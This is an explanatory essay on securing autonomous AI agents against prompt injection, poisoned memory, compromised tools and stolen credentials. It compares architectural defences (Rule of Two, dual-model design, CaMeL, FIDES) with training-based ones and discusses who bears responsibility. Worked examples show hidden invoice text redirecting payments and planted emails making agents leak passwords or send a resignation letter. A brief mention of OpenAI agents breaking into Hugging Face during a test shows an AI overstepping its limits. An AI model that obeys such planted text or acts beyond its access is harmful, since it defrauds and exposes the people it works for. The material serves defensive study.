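# Security by design for autonomous AI agents, and who is responsible when one is breached

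## What a breach of an AI agent is, and who stands behind an agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools on someone's behalf. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, so by itself it can only produce text. When connected to a mailbox, a database or a payment system, it can also send messages, change records or move money. Companies now use agents to write code, answer customers and do routine office work, and give the agents logins for these tasks.

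An AI agent poses a security problem because it reads material from strangers while holding its owner's permissions. A stranger who finds words that steer the agent can use those permissions. One proposed answer is security by design, which means making the system safe through its structure and default settings, and deciding on these before building it. Other engineers put more weight on training the model to resist manipulation, or on controls around the finished agent. Attacks still succeed, so people also dispute which of the companies behind an agent should be responsible for the damage.

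### The parts of an agent

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Working definitions are similar, however. The US standards agency, NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding, more commonly called the harness, is the ordinary code around the model that manages its prompts, memory and tool calls. Tools are functions the harness can run, such as "send this mail" or "look up this record". Memory is whatever the harness saves from one session and includes in the model's input in a later one. The execution environment is the computer on which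 all this runs, including its accounts and network connections.

A firm's accounts department might use an assistant of this kind to read supplier email, consult the supplier ledger (the firm's record of its suppliers and their bank accounts), draft payments and send email. When an invoice arrives, the harness combines the standing instructions, the list of tools, some notes from memory and the email into one long text, and passes it to the model. The model's output names a tool and gives the details, such as which supplier to look up in the ledger. The harness runs the lookup with the firm's login, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until a draft payment is ready, and a clerk releases the drafts at the end of the day.

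Now suppose a stranger sends an invoice in the name of a real supplier. The stranger has added a paragraph in white type on a white background, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and telling the assistant to enter the new account number in the ledger before it does anything else. The clerk who opens the invoice sees nothing odd, but the harness extracts all the text, including the hidden paragraph, and passes it to the model. If the model then outputs a ledger update, the harness carries it out, and later payments to the supplier go to the stranger's account, even though the name and amount on each are correct.

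A prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum traces it to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Ordinary software once had a similar problem, when attackers typed database commands into web forms and careless programs ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. The language models inside today's agents have no separate channel for data. A harness can label which text came from the developer, the user or an email, but the labels are more text in the same sequence. Training makes a model more likely to respect the labels but doesn't guarantee it, so an attacker can look for wording that gets the model to ignore them.

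The difficulty is only partly technical. An invoice is a request to pay, and the assistant would be useless if the contents of an email had no effect on what it did. The due date and the amount should change its behaviour, and sometimes a new account number should too, because suppliers do change banks.

### Four ways in

An agent is breached when an outsider gains use of its access by steering it, stealing its credentials, or corrupting its tools or memory. The invoice is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text reaches the agent through a web page, email, file or tool result. In a direct injection, the user types it in. The attacker only needs an address whose messages the assistant reads, not an account with the firm or a flaw in its network.

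Poisoned memory has a delayed effect. Suppose the hidden text only gets the assistant to save a note that this supplier has changed banks. Weeks later a genuine invoice comes in, the harness retrieves the note, and the assistant acts on it. Nothing in the invoice is suspicious. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an agent can keep relying on a false premise long after its source has gone, which also makes the breach hard to trace.

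A compromised tool is dangerous because it runs with some of the agent's access and because its output goes directly into the text that the model reads. If the accounts assistant relies on an outside service to turn scanned invoices into text, whoever controls that service can change the account number on every invoice, or add a hidden paragraph to each one, without emailing the firm.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can bypass the model altogether, so better model training does nothing to stop this kind of attack. An agent proves its identity to other services with keys or tokens, strings of characters that work like passwords. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from four allied countries, warns that attackers can steal these when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several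 agents or store them badly. A thief with the assistant's mail token can email suppliers in the firm's name.

Each of these requires an outside attacker. An agent can also do damage without one. NIST lists attacks on models, such as indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of training data, separately from uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security, for instance by pursuing a goal through a loophole. OpenAI's agents did something of the second kind in July 2026, when they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test. The agent in such a case intrudes on someone else's system, whereas in a breach an attacker gets in through the agent and the first victim is usually its owner. Criminals who use their own agents to attack other people's networks are a separate case, because those agents are doing what their owners want.

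The distinction affects who can address the problem and how. A firm can stop the invoice attack by keeping strangers' text away from its accounts assistant, but this would not stop an agent from taking a harmful shortcut on its own. Narrow permissions limit the damage in both cases.

### The confused deputy

The accounts assistant is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into using them. The stranger cannot log in to the ledger but gets at it through the assistant, which has access. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an attacker who uses a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under the trusted agent's identity.

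The ledger software works correctly throughout the invoice attack. It confirms that the request to change a bank account comes from the assistant's login, then makes the change. Nothing in the request shows that it began in a stranger's email. A stricter password policy or a better firewall would not help, because nobody has, in the usual sense, broken in.

### Where security by design comes from

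The idea that a system's structure should limit such damage is about as old as shared computers. In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for systems that many people use at once. They admitted that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, so they offered principles that could make the flaws fewer and less serious.

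The best known is least privilege: a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Suppose the firm gave the accounts assistant the ledger login of the clerk who used to do the work. That login can edit records, but the assistant only needs to read them. A read-only login would have stopped the stranger's ledger change. But the stranger could still have used the hidden text to ask the assistant to put the new account number in the draft payment, because the assistant's job includes drafting payments. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principle mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error.

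Two of their other principles bear on agents. Fail-safe defaults means that a program starts with no access and receives only what someone grants. The reason is that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to lock somebody out, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that withholds access tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means that the system checks authority for every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder added that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is hard to provide for agents. The assistant's ledger update comes partly from the firm's instructions and partly from the stranger's invoice, but it reaches the ledger under a single login.

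In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation had failed to thrive. The 1975 paper presented the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look.

For most of the history of commercial software, customers did much of the work of securing it, by installing patches and changing default passwords. The United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023 to persuade software makers to take on that work. In May 2024 the agency launched a pledge with seven goals, including progress on default passwords and security patching. By CISA's own count, the number of signers rose from 68 at the launch to more than 250. The *Secure by Design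 Pledge* describes itself as voluntary and not legally binding. Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry executives had pushed back against an earlier version with firmer commitments. It also reported in 2025 that the two officials in charge, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, were leaving the government and that the campaign's future was in doubt.

The initiative has survived, at least as a set of principles that CISA repeats. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, reports that a CISA official was still presenting new guidance as support for the initiative in July 2026. A month later the agency published a review of software vulnerabilities that again held producers responsible. There seems to be a long way to go, since the review found that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types of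 flaw that have been among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) points out that the agency did not explain why years of voluntary pledges had underdelivered. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (2026), CISA's strategy of October 2026 promises guidance on software security, and its first progress report is due within a year. On 9 November 2026 the campaign's former leaders, Zabierek and Lord (2026), announced a nonprofit to press the same case from outside government, in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*.

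Their case is strongest for defects that makers have known how to avoid for decades, which include many of the flaws in CISA's review. It fits prompt injection less well. Prompt injection is well documented and often easy to carry out, but nobody has a reliable cure for it inside the model, so model vendors can't yet meet a demand to eliminate it. It is more reasonable to demand that somebody build the rest of the agent on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail, though that leaves open who should be responsible for doing so.

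### The parties, and three senses of "responsible"

Six parties stand behind the accounts assistant, and each controls a different piece of it.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The company that trains and supplies the language model | How readily the model follows instructions that it meets in data |
| Agent developer | The software company that built the assistant and sells it | The harness, the memory, the choice of tools and the default permissions |
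| Deployer | The firm that puts the assistant to work | The data and logins that the assistant gets, and the firm's payment rules |
| Security team | The people inside the firm who protect its systems and respond to incidents | Monitoring, the storage of keys and the response to an attack |
| Tool providers | The makers of the mail connector, the ledger software and the scanning service | The code of each tool and what it returns |
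| Employee | The clerk who uses the assistant | The task, and the last look before the money leaves |

One organisation may hold several of these roles. A firm's own engineers may build the agent, and a model vendor may sell a finished one. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar list, but it uses "developers" to mean those responsible for the underlying models, which can mislead. It also adds the outside services that an agent deals with, such as merchants, which may be able to detect how much authority the agent has. The firm's bank would be in a similar position here. The Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility, which fits the table but leaves open who is responsible for the missing money. The Forum also represents companies that would have to bear some of that loss.

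Part of the trouble is that calling a party responsible for a breach may mean that it could have prevented the breach, that it is obliged to repair it, or that it is liable for the loss. Nearly everyone in the table is responsible in the first sense. The vendor could have trained the model more thoroughly, the agent developer could have stopped the agent from paying into accounts whose numbers came from emails, the firm could have required a phone call to the supplier before any change of bank details, and the clerk could have compared the account with last month's.

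Repair falls to fewer parties. Only the firm can restore its ledger and warn its supplier, and its security team will probably do most of that. Only the agent developer can change the harness for all its other customers, who are vulnerable to the same invoice. Responsibility for repairs doesn't determine who bears the loss. The firm has lost the money and may still owe the supplier, while the stranger, who is most plainly to blame, may be impossible to find. Whether the firm can recover anything from the agent developer or the model vendor depends on contracts and law, and a party that was well placed to prevent a breach may still not be liable for it.

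Arguments about agents often shift from one meaning of responsibility to another. Zabierek and Lord hold that responsibility should rest with those best positioned to prevent harm, by which they mean software makers. This moves from the first sense to the other two, so it needs a reason why the ability to prevent harm should create an obligation to do so. It also needs a finding about which maker is best positioned when an agent has several. Computer records, meanwhile, tend to point to the account that acted. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and treats it as the unit of accountability. The ledger's log will show that the accounts assistant changed the bank details with a login that the firm issued, and will contain no trace of the vendor, the developer or the stranger.

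## The case for building security into the agent's architecture

Even if the model inside the accounts assistant sometimes follows a stranger's instructions, the assistant's developer can still limit the harm. Engineers who favour an architectural defence assume that an attacker may control the model at any moment, and they design the rest of the system so that this control gains the attacker very little.

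Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with bad side effects on the system or its surroundings. An assistant that usually ignores instructions hidden in an invoice doesn't meet this standard, because it could still sometimes follow them.

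Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it is extremely hard to meet that standard by making the model itself robust. They point to image recognition, where researchers have worked for more than a decade on the problem of doctored images that fool models and still haven't solved it. Detectors make attacks harder, but many detectors are also language models, so an attacker can get through by fooling two models instead of one.

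A low failure rate is also less reassuring in security than elsewhere, because an attacker can try again. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that vendors advertise detectors that catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade. If each hostile invoice had an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who sent twenty would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learned from failed attempts could do better still.

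A read-only login, enforced by ordinary code, stops an agent from changing a ledger whatever its model outputs. This is a deterministic control. Model training and attack detectors are probabilistic controls, which work only some of the time. Supporters of the architectural view use both kinds, but they want the security guarantee to rest on the deterministic ones.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues admit that building security into the architecture limits what an agent can do. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on the current class of language models, so they ask which narrower agents can do useful work safely. Their case would weaken if training made models nearly immune to instructions planted in the text they read, or if the narrower agents proved too limited for anyone to want.

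### Why designers want to settle this early

Suppose the developer of the accounts assistant began with one ledger login, one ledger tool that both reads and writes, and a harness that adds every tool result to a single running text. These are the quickest choices, and they work well in a demonstration. After the first fraud, a security engineer wants to stop emails from influencing bank details. That requires splitting the login, but the ledger software may not offer permissions that narrow. The tool that drafts payments may also accept a sentence of free text, and then no simple check can pick out the account number.

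The worst trouble comes from combining the agent's inputs into one running text. Once the harness has merged the clerk's request, the ledger entry and the invoice, and the model has produced an output from them, no record remains of where the account number came from. Without such a record, nobody can enforce a rule about strangers' data. To create one, the developer has to change how data moves through the whole agent, as well as all the prompts that assumed the model would read everything.

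The case for building security in from the start can be overstated. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces a security module that tracks where data came from, and says developers can add it later "without changing your tools". But someone still has to describe the tools to the module. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* covers a similar system for tools from other makers. For each tool, the developer specifies a structured format for its results, writes a function that works out where those results came from, and writes or chooses a policy on when the agent may use the tool. Cruder settings, based on whether a tool only reads data or can also destroy it, take less effort. So it seems a developer can retrofit a good architecture, but the work grows with the number of tools and with how carelessly the first version mixed its data.

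### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick way to spot a dangerous design. It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can plant text where an agent with all three will read it can get the agent to fetch the private data and send it out, but the theft fails if the agent lacks any one of them.

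An agent's ability to send data out is easy to overlook. An agent that cannot send email may still be able to load an image from a web address or display a link for its user to click, and either address can contain stolen data. Willison lists more than a dozen products with flaws of this kind, from ChatGPT to Slack, and reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data could take out. Someone who assembles an agent from parts doesn't have that remedy. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, makes it easy to combine a mail tool from one company with a database tool from another, and neither company can see that the combination is dangerous.

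The accounts assistant has the full trifecta because it reads the supplier ledger, receives email from anyone, and sends email. The stranger could therefore use hidden instructions in an email to make it send out every supplier's bank details. But the invoice fraud only requires changing a record, so no data has to leave the firm. An assistant that could edit the ledger but not send anything outside the firm would pass Willison's test, and the firm could still lose the money.

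Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and closes this gap by widening its terms. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the following properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run on its own; it needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

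The accounts assistant has all three properties, so its developer has to remove one. Removing [A] would mean accepting email only from trusted senders. That works for a personal assistant that reads mail from close friends, but an accounts department has to deal with new suppliers, and a thief who had taken over a trusted supplier's mailbox would still get through. Removing [B] would cut off access to the ledger, and the assistant would be too limited to be worth buying.

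The clerk's approval of payments isn't enough to remove [C], because nobody approves changes to the ledger, where the fraud happens. To follow Meta's rule by removing [C], the developer would have to add a second approval at the ledger update, ideally one that shows the old account number beside the new one.

Meta applies the rule per session, and a new session starts with a fresh context window, which is the text that the model receives. But a poisoned note from memory can carry a stranger's text into that window, so a session that reads no email may still have property [A], which a developer who counts only live sources will miss.

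Meta concedes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It also expects that some attractive uses will not fit the rule, such as an agent that works in the background with no user there to ask.

### What each design pattern gives up

The trifecta and the Rule of Two identify combinations to avoid. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that developers can build instead. All six separate untrusted text from the agent's choice of actions, and each prevents the agent from doing something an unrestricted agent could do.

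The strictest pattern is the action-selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of commands, and nothing the commands return goes back to the model. A clerk could ask in ordinary words for the overdue invoices, and the software would display them. Because the invoices never reach the model, they can't steer it. But the agent can't read what it retrieves or handle requests that its developer didn't foresee. This may suit a shop's customer-service bot, which mostly points people to the right page, but not the accounts assistant, whose job is to read invoices.

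In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and the harness runs only those calls. If the plan is to read an invoice, look up the supplier and draft a payment, a stranger's request in the invoice to update the ledger fails because the plan has no such step. The drawback is that the agent can't change course when it finds something unexpected. The stranger can also still influence what goes into each step, including the account number on the draft payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that harmless-looking steps can be enough for an attack. For example, an agent that plans only to find and move files could still move sensitive ones to a public drive.

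In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model with no power to act reads each document and returns an answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no. Other software then combines the answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of an agent that searches a set of files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A hostile file can at worst be counted as an invoice, which a forger could achieve with an ordinary fake. However, the agent can no longer read documents together, for instance to notice from the wording of two invoices that they bill for the same delivery.

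Context minimisation defends against a different attacker, the user. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slips in an instruction to offer a huge discount. The harness has the model turn the request into a database query, deletes the customer's message, and then has the model write a reply from the query's results. Only the parts of the message that made it into the query can affect the reply. The accounts assistant would need this pattern only if suppliers could chat with it directly.

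The other two patterns, one using a pair of models and the other a model that writes programs, have had the most influence on later work and need a longer explanation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to be enough.

These restrictions make an agent slightly less useful for some jobs and much less useful for others. An email assistant rarely needs to change its next step because of what a stranger's message says, so it can follow a fixed plan and still do most of its job. For an agent that writes software, the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider keeps all outside documentation away from the main model, except for a strictly formatted list of functions with names limited to, say, 30 characters. The agent would then lack the explanations and examples that programmers mainly use to learn a library.

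### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, sits between them.

He traces a request to summarise the latest email. The privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model, which then outputs an instruction to summarise $VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and again returns only the name. Finally, the privileged model outputs an instruction to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller replaces the name with the summary. An instruction planted in the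 email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches a model that can act.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is one of those categories and pass it on, because a word from a short list cannot contain an instruction.

This design limits the agent considerably, because the privileged model, which does the planning, can't see untrusted text. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes software much more complicated, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model removes all the protection. It also relies on the user being trustworthy, and a corrupted summary could persuade the user to copy something harmful into the conversation.

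*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, identifies a further problem: planted text that cannot change the steps in a plan can still change the values used in them. Willison (2025) concedes the point in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and retells the paper's example. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and planted text in the notes can get it to return the attacker's address instead. The controller then sends the document to the attacker. In the accounts department, the stranger's account number could likewise pass from the invoice to the payment without the privileged model ever receiving it.

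### CaMeL and the hostile invoice

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) to close this gap. It keeps the two models but has the privileged one write a program. A special interpreter runs the program line by line and attaches tags, called capabilities, to each piece of data to record where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these tags against policies before each tool call.

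Suppose a clerk tells the accounts assistant, "Draft the payment for the invoice that Harlow Paper sent today." The privileged model receives this sentence and a list of the tools, and nothing else. It might write:

```
email    = find_email(sender="Harlow Paper", date="today")
details  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
supplier = find_in_ledger("Harlow Paper")
draft_payment(payee=supplier, account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
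```

Today's invoice is from the stranger and contains a hidden instruction to update the ledger. But the program was finished before anyone opened the invoice, and none of its steps updates the ledger. The quarantined model may well follow the instruction, but it has no tools, so it can only return the stranger's account number as the answer to the question.

The interpreter now holds an account number and an amount. It labels both as coming from email, because a derived value inherits the label of its source. The payee has a different label, since the name came from the clerk and the record from the ledger. Before `draft_payment` runs, the interpreter applies the firm's policies, one of which requires an account number from email to match the supplier's entry in the ledger.

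| Input to the payment | Value | Label | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Harlow Paper | Clerk's request and ledger | Must be in the ledger | Passes |
| Account number | The stranger's | Email | Must match the ledger | Blocks the payment |
| Amount | As the invoice states | Email | None | Passes |

The payment stops, and the assistant can ask the clerk about the account number, which differs from the one on file. The clerk can then phone the supplier. The original assistant instead asked the clerk to release a payment on which nothing looked wrong. A genuine change of banks would also stop the payment, which is probably what the firm wants.

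The developer could also have the program take the account number straight from the ledger instead of extracting it from the invoice. That is simpler and equally safe against this attack. However, if Harlow Paper really had changed banks, the assistant would send money to a closed account without flagging the change.

No policy covers the payment amount, so a false amount gets through. Suppose the visible invoice is for €940, but an instruction in a hidden paragraph makes the quarantined model report €9,400. The interpreter correctly labels the figure as coming from email, finds no rule about amounts, and drafts the payment. The account number still has to match, so the money goes to Harlow Paper, which would benefit a dishonest supplier rather than an outside thief.

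The amount on an invoice can only come from the invoice, so a rule that accepts only trusted amounts would block every payment. The firm instead needs a rule that compares the amount with something a stranger cannot alter, such as the purchase order, or one that sends large payments to a person for approval. Accountants devised such rules long before language models existed, to catch suppliers who print the wrong figure. CaMeL reduces this form of prompt injection to ordinary invoice fraud, so the firm's protection against it depends on how well these rules work.

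The protection is therefore only as complete as the policies. Willison calls CaMeL the first mitigation he has seen that claims strong guarantees, but he also quotes its creators, who say they have not solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and users who get too many approval requests start approving everything. Willison admits that he has trouble with such policies himself after two decades around application security. For the accounts assistant, the developer can build the interpreter, but only the firm can specify that accounts must match the ledger and amounts a purchase order.

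The quarantined model only has to pull facts out of text, so a small model on the firm's own computers may be good enough. As a side benefit, the company that supplies the privileged model would then never receive the invoices.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, the practice of labelling data by origin and secrecy and restricting where it can go. The idea is older than language models, and web browsers use versions of it to prevent data theft. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), develops its general form for agents.

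Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the mildest label that is at least as strict as both, an operation called a join and written ⊔. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that both sets share. If the clerk and Harlow Paper may read an email, and the clerk and the finance director may read the ledger, then:

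{clerk, Harlow Paper} ⊔ {clerk, finance director} = {clerk}

Only the clerk may see a reply that draws on both the email and the ledger, and the assistant may not send it to Harlow Paper on its own authority.

The agent checks two kinds of policy before a tool call. The first, for consequential actions, allows the call only if the decision to make it and all the values passed to it are trusted. If ℓ₀ is the integrity label of the decision and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the values, then ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ must equal T (trusted). The second, for secrets, lets data out only if everyone who will receive it belongs to its set of permitted readers. Costa and colleagues observe that the secrecy policy alone doesn't prevent prompt injection, because a stranger could still steer the agent. It does limit what the stranger can get out of the agent.

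Language models make the labels hard to track. No one can reliably tell which words in a model's input influenced its output, so a cautious system gives the output the joined label of everything the model read. After the assistant reads a single supplier email, all its later decisions are untrusted, and the rule for consequential actions stops its work.

The dual-model design avoids this by keeping all outside text away from the privileged model. Costa and colleagues' own agent, FIDES, hides a piece of data behind a variable name only if reading it would make the model's current label stricter. Entries from the firm's ledger can therefore stay in view while the body of an invoice is hidden. FIDES also plans one step at a time, so the model can use what it learns from trusted data in later steps.

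FIDES also needs a way to handle requests like "if there is an invoice in today's mail, draft a payment", where the next step depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, while a data-independent task can be solved by the same sequence of tool calls whatever the data. FIDES can ask a quarantined model a question and force the answer into a fixed type. The answer's label then also records its type, and types are ranked by how much information they can hold, from yes/no at the bottom, through a choice from a list, to free text at the top. A yes/no answer holds only one bit, so a stranger can flip it and make the assistant look for an invoice that isn't there, but cannot fit a new instruction into it. A policy may therefore reasonably let the answer influence the next step.

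Developers can also set policies for each value separately. For example, Costa and colleagues describe a message whose recipient must be trusted but whose content may come from a web search. The decision to send the message is then safe, but its content may still be false. In another of their examples, an email contains an instruction to summarise it as nothing, and the agent sends a blank summary to the right person.

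An agent built this way cannot do some jobs, because they require it to follow instructions in the data it reads. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks and attacks. Its policies stopped every injection, though it completed fewer tasks than an agent without them. They classed 43.8% of the banking tasks as data-dependent. Many of these require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES refuses to do by design. The accounts assistant has the same problem if a real supplier emails to ask for payment in two instalments, because the labels do not distinguish a reasonable request from a fraudulent one when both arrive by email.

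Another limit of the guarantees is that FIDES controls where data goes but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the assistant sends reminders only when the firm's balance is low, a supplier who gets one learns something about the balance. Costa and colleagues decided against blocking such inferences because doing so would essentially bar the agent from any public action after it reads anything secret.

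They also assume that the user's messages, the agent's configuration and the descriptions of its tools are trustworthy. Of the four ways into an agent, information-flow control is therefore strongest against indirect prompt injection. It also covers poisoned memory if the harness saves each note with its label. The rules still hold against a hostile scanning service if the developer has labelled its output untrusted, but a hostile ledger tool with a trusted label would defeat them. Information-flow control doesn't stop a thief who has stolen the assistant's mail token, because the thief can use the token without going through the policy check.

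When agents delegate work to other agents, the labels need to travel with the data. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an extension called multi-CaMeL, in which agents send each other trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another. The receiving agent's planner never gets the data mixed in with its instructions.

### Products that use these designs

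Agent makers report using parts of these designs in shipped products, mostly as options or as one layer among several. Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can click and type on websites for its user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), from Chrome's security team, describes a "User Alignment Critic" that draws partly on the dual-model design and CaMeL. The critic is a separate model that reviews each action the agent proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the unfiltered web page, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly.

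However, Chrome's planning model still reads untrusted pages, which the dual-model design and CaMeL prevent. The critic is also a language model, so its verdicts are probabilistic. Google Cloud promises that the critic will veto a hijacked action "instantly". Parker is more careful, describing layers that make attacks difficult and costly.

Some of those layers are deterministic. Chrome requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and limits model-generated web addresses to known public ones. It also limits which sites the agent can use for a given task. The full design keeps one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also act, but Google launched a simpler version with only the second list.

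Microsoft has followed the research more closely. In May 2026 it released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft demonstrates FIDES on an agent that sorts bug reports in a public code repository. A stranger files a report that ends with a fake system message requesting a file of passwords. The model follows the instruction and reads the file, which FIDES permits. But the contents are labeled private, so when the model tries to post them in a public comment, FIDES blocks the call or leaves the decision to a person. By default, FIDES also hides the stranger's text from the main model and passes it to a quarantined model.

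GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has added experimental support to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant. Users have to turn it on, and Microsoft says it covers only selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server. That server can label material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. This is a sensible approximation, but if an employee pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the server would label it as trusted.

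FIDES in Agent Framework is experimental too, and developers have to opt in. It also departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats everything the tool returns as trusted and public. An accounts assistant with an unlabelled mail tool would therefore handle every emailed invoice as if the firm had written it. Microsoft acknowledges this and has asked developers whether they would accept a stricter default.

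## The case for training the model to resist manipulation

People who favour training want a model with the judgement of a competent clerk. If a supplier emails asking to be paid in two instalments, the clerk could agree or ask a manager, and would still ignore a line in the same email telling her to change the ledger. An agent under strict information-flow rules can't act on the supplier's request for instalments.

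In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI says it wants users to trust its agent as they would a highly competent, security-aware colleague. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user. Users may ask the agent to do almost anything a person can do in a browser, and it may encounter hostile text in an email, a calendar invitation, a shared document or a forum post. The developer of an accounts assistant can write policies for a handful of tools, but nobody can write them in advance for every website and task.

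Training also helps protect agents whose developers have done nothing about security, because a vendor that makes its model harder to manipulate improves every agent that uses it. Architectural defences require somebody to label the tools and write the policies for each agent, and an employee who quickly connects a model to a mailbox won't do that. When OpenAI's internal testing found a new class of attack on Atlas in late 2025, the company trained a new version of the model against it and sent that version to every Atlas user.

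The Frontier Model Forum supports using both training and deterministic controls, since the controls alone may not give developers the balance of security and usefulness they want. So the disagreement is mostly about how much an agent's security should depend on the model. That depends on how far training can lower the attack success rate, and on whether a rate that is low in a vendor's own test stays low against attacks the vendor has never seen.

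### Whom the model should obey

An older method trains the model to follow a ranking of instruction sources, known as an instruction hierarchy. The developer's standing instructions outrank the user's requests, and text from emails, web pages and tools has no authority of its own. Trainers give the model many examples in which these sources conflict, and reward outputs that follow the higher-ranking one. If a clerk tells the accounts assistant to skip the developer's payment limit, the model should decline. If an invoice contains an instruction to update the ledger, the model should treat it as part of the invoice's text and carry on with the clerk's task.

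The ranking covers commands, but a stranger can also do harm with a false statement. "Our bank details have changed" contains no order, so a model could follow the ranking perfectly and still copy the stranger's account number into a payment. Another weakness is that training examples written by hand cover only the tricks the trainers thought of.

### Training against a simulated attacker

OpenAI trains another model to invent the tricks. For Atlas it used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat what succeeds. The attacking model drafts an injection, such as a hostile email, and submits it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model revises and resubmits its draft several times before finalising it. OpenAI doesn't show those reasoning records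 to outsiders, so its attacker can learn more from each failure than a criminal could.

OpenAI's automated attacker found an attack in which an email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the request and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks it finds this way, giving priority to those that still work.

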